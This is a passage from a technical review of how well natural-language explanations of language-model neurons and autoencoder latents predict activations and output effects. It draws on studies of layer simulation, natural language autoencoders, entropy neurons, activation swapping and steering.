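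Another drawback of quantile normalisation is that it gives the predictions the same variance as the real activations, σ², however unreliable the predictions are. If their correlation with the real activations is *r*, their average squared error is 2(1 − r)σ². Always predicting the mean activation gives an error of σ², so the normalised predictions do better only if *r* is above 0.5. OpenAI's rescaling avoids this problem because its error is (1 − r²)σ², which is never above σ².

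At a correlation of 0.3, the errors would be 1.4σ² and 0.91σ². Correlations that low are common on ordinary text, as in Chen's test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the damage in Paulo and Belrose's experiment may therefore come from the calibration method rather than the explanations.

### What happened to the loss

To make the losses easier to interpret, Paulo and Belrose compared them with those of Pythia checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

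| Change to the model | Checkpoint with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of the training data |
| Transcoder with all latents simulated and normalised | 10–15% of the data |
| Layer's output set to zero | about the same as the row above |
| Transcoder with simulated latents, not normalised | barely trained |

The percentages are rough, because the loss of the checkpoints doesn't fall steadily during training.

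When every latent was simulated, the model did about as well as if the layer had produced nothing. Paulo and Belrose add that ignoring the explanations and marking every latent as inactive would have done only slightly worse. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next.

They also replaced only a fraction of the latents, choosing either those with the highest detection scores or a random selection. Replacing the best-scoring latents did slightly less damage than zeroing, while replacing random ones did more. Higher detection scores also went with higher specificity and sensitivity. The scores therefore contain useful information about which latents a simulator can replace, though even the best-scoring latents were barely better than zeros. (Some of the difference between the two selections could have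 another cause. If well-explained latents have less influence on the output, replacing them does less damage whatever their explanations say.)

One version of the experiment did clearly better than zeroing. In it, Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the real activations on the test prompts (the empirical distribution) instead of to activations from 10 million tokens. This helped because latents activate so rarely. A typical latent activates on one token in a thousand, so it should activate about ten times in 10,000 prompts, but by chance it might activate only four times. Matching to the larger sample would still leave ten predictions active, while matching to the test prompts would leave four.

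This gives the simulation data on how often and how strongly each latent activates in the test prompts, but not on which prompts activate it. Such data wouldn't be available for new text. OpenAI's rescaling used similar data.

Paulo and Belrose expect the two versions to converge with more data, and think simulation would then beat zeroing. Using only 1,000 prompts for calibration made the results much worse, which fits this expectation. But they lacked the resources to test it with 100,000 prompts, which would take more than three billion predictions.

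### The arithmetic of false positives

Paulo and Belrose blame the poor results mainly on low specificity. On any token, 32 of the latents are active and 32,736 are not. Even a simulator with 99% specificity would wrongly mark about 327 latents as active (Paulo and Belrose give the figure as 320), ten times the number that really are. They measured a specificity of only around 80%.

The last column of the table is the precision if the simulator also finds all 32 active latents, which is the best case:

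| Specificity | Latents wrongly marked active | Precision at best |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 3,274 | 1% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

A correlation score for a single latent can hide this problem. An explanation with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about six false alarms in OpenAI's 640 tokens. If it also made six correct predictions and missed no activations, it would still score about 0.7. But if every latent in the layer had the same false-alarm rate, each token would have hundreds of false activations alongside the 32 real ones. Top-and-random sampling's bias towards over-broad explanations therefore matters much more for a whole layer than for one unit.

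### A larger model and better simulators

In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, replacing the activations of the whole autoencoder with simulated ones almost completely destroyed the model's performance. This suggests that the poor results with Pythia 160M and Llama 3 8B aren't limited to small subject models.

The researchers then tested the simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, on the latents active at the last token of each text and on 1,000 random inactive ones. Its specificity was just over 90%, meaning it wrongly predicted that just under 10% of the inactive latents were active. Across 131,000 latents, that error rate would produce about 13,000 false activations on each token. When the researchers counted only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 latents remained, but these almost never included one that was actually active.

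They also tried several ways to raise sensitivity:

| Simulator | Share of active latents found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanations from top texts only | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanations from the whole activation range | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given each explanation's fuzzing score | 58% |

A simulator almost nine times larger found barely more of the active latents. Giving the simulator a measure of each explanation's reliability helped much more, presumably because it could then give less weight to the bad ones. Even among active latents alone, the predicted strengths correlated with the real ones at only 0.16 to 0.21. Stronger simulators than these 2024 ones might do better, but no simulator can supply a distinction that the explanation leaves out. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from pairs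 of very similar latents, to bring out how they differ.

Their test on Pythia also had little room to show an improvement. The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data, and zeroing the layer raised it to that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15%. Even perfect explanations could only have moved the result from the 10–15% level to the 25% level. For the sparse autoencoder, the loss with real activations was already close to that of a 10% checkpoint.

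The test was also lenient because the researchers simulated activations only on the last token of each prompt, so the model processed all the earlier tokens normally. Their main figures are medians, which don't show how much damage the replacement did on the worst-affected prompts.

### Turning a whole activation vector into text

Simulating a layer one unit at a time requires thousands of explanations, each of which can cause false alarms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead use one text to describe the whole activation vector. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives the residual stream at one layer and one token and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into a vector.

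The researchers first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text. They then train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original vector. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always predicting the mean vector)

This has the same form as the ablation score, but it measures errors in the activations rather than changes in the output. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

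Those figures aren't comparable with a simulator's score. A simulator has to predict activations on new text from an explanation written earlier. The verbalizer has access to each token's activation and writes a new description of it.

No one seems to have published a figure for how well these reconstructions preserve a model's ordinary next-token predictions. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a suitable test for sparse autoencoders, replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and putting the resulting loss on the same scale as an ablation score, with the mean vector as the baseline.

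The fraction of variance explained can't replace this test, because the variance may lie mostly in directions that matter little. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B. Sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only 67% of the variance outside the one direction in which activations vary most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to the same length, which may reduce the problem for their method.

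### Editing the text

Most of the available evidence about outputs comes from edited descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit details to mouse details, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the real activation. This steered the rhyme successfully about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common.

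Adding a difference is much easier than replacing the activation, because errors the reconstructor makes in both versions cancel out and the rest of the real activation stays in place. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. This shows that a text-based reconstruction can carry enough information to control a particular word, at least at a well-chosen layer, but not that the model's other predictions would stay the same.

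Later work also uses the method mainly to steer models or read their activations. *VERS* (2026) edits descriptions of a small reasoning model's activations, converts the edits into one fixed direction and adds it at paragraph breaks, so the original activation again stays in place. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) discusses Oracle Lens, another method that can turn descriptions back into activations, but compares only the concepts that the methods name.

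### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A text can also allow a good reconstruction without being a good explanation. For example, the verbalizer could copy the text that the subject model read, and the reconstructor could process it much as the subject model did. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does.

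Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on peculiar wording. On average, deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

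False claims are very common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. In each one, the source text failed to support or contradicted more than 75% of the claims. Even so, a language model that read only the descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source texts correctly. A description can give the right topic and grammar while inventing the names and details. (A true claim about the model's own processing would also count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it, so the share of false claims may be lower.)

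Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults in the descriptions increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either study.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training can also remove useful information from descriptions. They tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed the method behind a maths answer or the period in which a book was written. On both tests, the descriptions improved early in training and then got worse, even though the activations reconstructed from them kept getting more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that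 this information may help reconstruction less than other details do, so training gradually replaces it.

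## Whether explanations describe a neuron's effect on the output

Even if a neuron's simulated activations leave the output unchanged, the explanation may not mention the neuron's effect at all.

### Right activations, missing effect

An explanation can score perfectly without describing a neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI's full-stop neuron, for example, might either make a capital letter more likely or count sentences. In both cases, a simulator given the explanation "full stops" can predict the neuron's activations perfectly, so the explanation gets an ablation score of 1.

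A neuron affects later layers through its activation multiplied by its output weights. The ablation test replaces only the activation and leaves the output weights and later layers unchanged, so correct activations produce the correct effect regardless of which explanation they came from. OpenAI lists the lack of information about downstream effects as a limitation of its method.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

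A neuron's effect on the output can be hard to guess even from a correct description of the texts that activate it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence but rarely change which token is most likely.

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. If all the logits shrink by the same factor, the model becomes less certain but the order of the tokens stays the same:

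| Next token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 2 | 67% | 1 | 51% |
| and | 1 | 24% | 0.5 | 31% |
| full stop | 0 | 9% | 0 | 19% |

"Entropy neurons", named after a measure of uncertainty, shrink the logits indirectly. They add large values to the model's internal vector in directions that barely affect the logits. The final layer normalisation then scales the whole vector down to a standard size, which shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

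To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small to their mean activations, one at a time, and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's scaling factor held at its original value. This removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in four other families of models, including LLaMA2 7B.

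One of the strongest, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, responds to repetition. When the researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, it became much more confident on the second pass, because it could copy from the first. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first pass lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron therefore makes the model less confident, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents a very large loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

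An explainer that received only the activating texts might describe this neuron as responding to "repeated passages". That description could be accurate enough to score well on both correlation and ablation, but a reader would not learn from it that the neuron lowers the model's confidence.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues found an average F1 of only 0.56 for high-scoring explanations. They also tested whether neurons affect the output as the explanations suggest, by moving an activation from one prompt to another.

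One example uses the prompt "The year after Y is". A model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". Researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace one neuron's activation with its activation on the second. If that neuron alone represented the year, the model would output "2001".

Their measure of success is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected output. They used 256 pairs for each task and included only words for which GPT-2 XL already completed the prompt correctly. The tasks covered six concepts that together account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations:

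| Concept | Share of all explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Choose the past tense; tell whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office someone held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the past tense; name the next day |
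| Plural endings | 0.1% | Match a verb to its subject; match a pronoun to its noun |

Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a ranking up to all of them. They compared ranking the neurons by the scores of GPT-4's explanations that mentioned the concept, by how selectively each neuron activated on the concept's tokens, and at random.

Neurons chosen by their activations had by far the largest effect. On most tasks, those chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. On numbers, they had more effect than random neurons but still much less than those chosen by activation. Using the explanations to choose neurons would therefore have been almost no help in editing how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or locations.

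The comparison somewhat favored the activation ranking, because it used the test prompts themselves. Most of the explanations were also poor by OpenAI's own measure. Only about 1,700 scored at least 0.8, which is at most about 2% of the 80,000. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the explanations in bulk than against using the best of them.

Many explanations also don't imply that a neuron would pass the swap test. If a neuron has the same activation on every year, "years" describes its inputs correctly, but swapping its activation between "2023" and "2000" changes nothing. This could explain why an accurately described neuron fails, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between the rankings, because the neurons in the activation ranking were also chosen for responding to the concept in general, and they did change the output.

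### Whether one neuron is too small a unit

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. One could reply that no explanation of a single neuron could pass such a test, because models spread information over many neurons.

Suppose a model's logit for "2024" is 10 higher than its logit for "2001", and 1,000 neurons contribute equally to this difference. Swapping all of them would turn the lead of 10 into a deficit of 10, so swapping any one of them reduces the lead by only 0.02, to 9.98, and the output stays the same. Every neuron would fail the test even if its explanation described its small contribution perfectly.

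In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that responded most selectively to a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues saw an effect only when they swapped several consecutive layers together. They conclude that single neurons are probably not the best unit for explaining a model's behaviour.

The reply doesn't hold for every neuron. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. For neurons with less influence, a fairer test would measure how the probabilities shift rather than whether the most likely token changes.

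### Effects beyond the top inputs

A neuron's effect is also spread over many inputs. When Oikarinen and Weng set ResNet-50's neurons to zero, the top 0.2% of images accounted for only about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. MILAN bases its explanations on the top 15 images out of 50,000, which accounted for 0.26% of the effect.

The top 0.2% of pictures accounted for a larger share of the total effect in later layers: 0.3% in the first layer and 2.0% in the last block of layers. Even in the last block, someone who studied a neuron only on its top pictures would miss nearly all of its effect.

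Setting neurons to zero may exaggerate the spread. If a neuron is moderately active on most pictures, setting it to zero disturbs the model on all of them, whereas setting it to its mean activation would hardly change the output for a picture with a typical activation.

### Explanations written from promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write explanations from evidence about a unit's output, which they gathered in two ways:

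- **VocabProj** uses the unit's output weights. It applies the model's final normalisation to them and then the step that normally produces logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- **TokenChange** uses an intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts, fix the unit at a high activation, and list the tokens whose logits change most.

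They compared these explanations with ordinary ones written from the top-activating texts, using about 12,000 neurons and latents from four language models. Each explanation had to pass two tests.

For the input test, a language model read the explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The explanation passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the subject model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen units, which gave three sets of 12 short texts. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the explanation. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

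Explanations written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and explanations written from promoted tokens did better on the output test. The gaps often reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Explanations that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

The most direct evidence about high-scoring explanations comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which included explanations that Choi and colleagues' system had selected for their high simulation scores. Selecting for high scores gave the best results of any method on the input test, which measures how well an explanation describes what activates a neuron, but the selected explanations still did worse on the output test than explanations written from the tokens a neuron promotes.

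Each test favours explanations written from similar evidence, so these results don't show that one kind of explanation is better overall. The output test also uses artificially high activations, which may have effects that the unit never has in normal use. Even the best combined explanations passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual stream latents and 45% to 50% for MLP units.

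### Scoring an explanation of the effect

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which measures how well an explanation fits the text that a model writes when researchers amplify a latent. First, an explainer receives ten prompts with the tokens that the intervention promotes most after each one, and summarises them. The subject model then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once with the intervention and once without. A second language model, the scorer, reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation:

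score = average of [ ln P(explanation | text with intervention) − ln P(explanation | normal text) ]

If the scorer gives the explanation "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after a normal continuation and 0.10 after an altered one, that pair contributes ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6.

A very strong intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is easy to explain but uninformative. The researchers therefore adjusted each intervention until it caused a fixed KL divergence from the normal output, and compared scores only at equal strength. Explanations of a trained autoencoder's latents scored higher than explanations of random latents, and higher than the same explanations after shuffling. This suggests the score measures something about the latents' effects.

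In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One latent in this layer makes the model write words related to reputation. Its inputs have no simple description because it activates wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common. The explanation of its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

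The negative correlation shows that the latents with the most easily described inputs were not the ones with the most easily described effects. The two scores applied to different explanations of the same latent, one written from activating texts and the other from the effects of the intervention, so the correlation doesn't mean that high-scoring explanations tend to be wrong about the output. The correlation was close to zero in early layers and in layer 41, so the negative relationship may not be a general pattern.

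### Four measures for one explanation

A single explanation can also get separate scores for its account of the inputs and of the effect. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

- **Clarity** is high if texts written to fit the explanation activate the unit more than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness** is high if existing texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than texts that don't.
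- **Purity** is high if the unit's strong activations occur only on texts that contain the concept.
- **Faithfulness** is high if changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers try several changes to the activation and have a language model judge how many of the resulting texts contain the concept. With *R* for the highest share at any setting and *R₀* for the share when the unit is set to zero,

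faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or 0 if *R* is below *R₀*. If the concept appears in 2% of texts with the unit at zero and in 21% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.19/0.98, or about 0.19.

The table gives average results for latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Evidence for the explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts, Puri and colleagues' prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
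| Existing explanations on Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tokens promoted by the latent's weights | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better prompts improved all three input measures but left faithfulness unchanged. Giving the explainer 50 activating texts instead of 5 had the same effect. Explanations written from the tokens a neuron promotes were the most faithful, in line with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, but had the lowest clarity.

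For the model's MLP neurons, faithfulness averaged 0.01 to 0.03. The measure takes the best of several settings, so values this low could be due to chance. But the comparison with latents isn't fair, because the researchers set latents to multiples of their highest observed activation, whereas they multiplied each neuron's existing activation. If a neuron is nearly inactive on a text, even a large multiplier has little effect.

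Low faithfulness also doesn't mean that an explanation is wrong about a unit's inputs. "Full stops" could perfectly describe what activates a neuron and still score 0, because the neuron's effect is to produce capital letters.

Puri and colleagues also examined Choi and colleagues' explanations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and worse purity, so a high simulation score was also a weak predictor of the other input measures.

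### How often the two sides differ

Whether a unit's inputs resemble its effects depends partly on its layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 2,600 latents from Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma 2 9B. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens its weights promote most.

The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes.

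In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both. An explanation written from activating tokens is therefore especially likely to miss a latent's effect on the output in later layers, where latents usually promote tokens other than the ones they activate on.

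A token list can also mislead. One latent in an early layer activates on the word "primary", and its weights also project to "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Later layers had turned the latent's signal into a prediction of the next word. The intervention revealed this effect, which VocabProj would have missed.

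Two studies have compared descriptions of what activates individual latents with descriptions of the latents' effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared explanations based on activating texts with explanations from VocabProj. Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes and revises both kinds of description, and finds a latent's effect by amplifying it in texts that naturally activate it.

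| Study | Same concept | Different but related | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 100 latents | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues, 215 latents | 29% | 64% | 7% |

(The 46% combines two of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' categories, one where the output description is broader and one where the two descriptions complement each other.)

Liu and colleagues describe a latent that activates on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", which they count as the same concept. Another activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai", which they count as related. A third activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no clear link between the two.

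In both studies, most latents' effects differed from what activated them, but the two were usually related. The exact shares depend on judgement, since another researcher might count tourism and tourist destinations as one concept. Both studies used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models and included only latents whose descriptions had passed tests for both activation and effect. They don't show how often an ordinary neuron's effect differs from what activates it.

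The difference matters most to people who use explanations to steer a model, meaning to change its output by amplifying chosen latents. Arad and colleagues improved steering two- to threefold by discarding latents with low output scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents whose activations correlate with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to find those that can produce it. Some newer work, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), evaluates explanations with separate input and output scores from the start.

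### Effects that aren't about particular words

Most of these output tests detect words or topics that a unit promotes, so they are poorly suited to neurons that regulate the model's confidence, such as entropy neurons. For an entropy neuron, VocabProj would return a list of tokens with nearly equal scores, because the neuron's weights barely affect the logits directly. Amplifying the neuron would probably make the model's text more random without moving it towards a topic that a judge could match to an explanation.

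Even a clear list of tokens may not show such an effect. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 410M that promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. "Promotes rare words" would correctly summarize its weights but omit its effect on the model's predictions. Because the model tends to overpredict common tokens, the neuron brings those predictions closer to overall token frequencies and makes them less confident.

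Puri and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their faithfulness measure. It hardly detects a neuron's effect when the neuron suppresses a concept that is already rare. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their token lists may not capture units that track something other than word meaning, such as a token's position in the text.

Researchers can detect some of these effects by measuring more than which tokens a neuron promotes. Stolfo and colleagues measured how ablating a neuron changed the entropy of the model's predictions. They also compared the change in loss on tokens the model had predicted correctly with the change on tokens it had got wrong. These measurements revealed the hedging role of neuron 2378, which neither its activating texts nor a list of promoted tokens would have shown.
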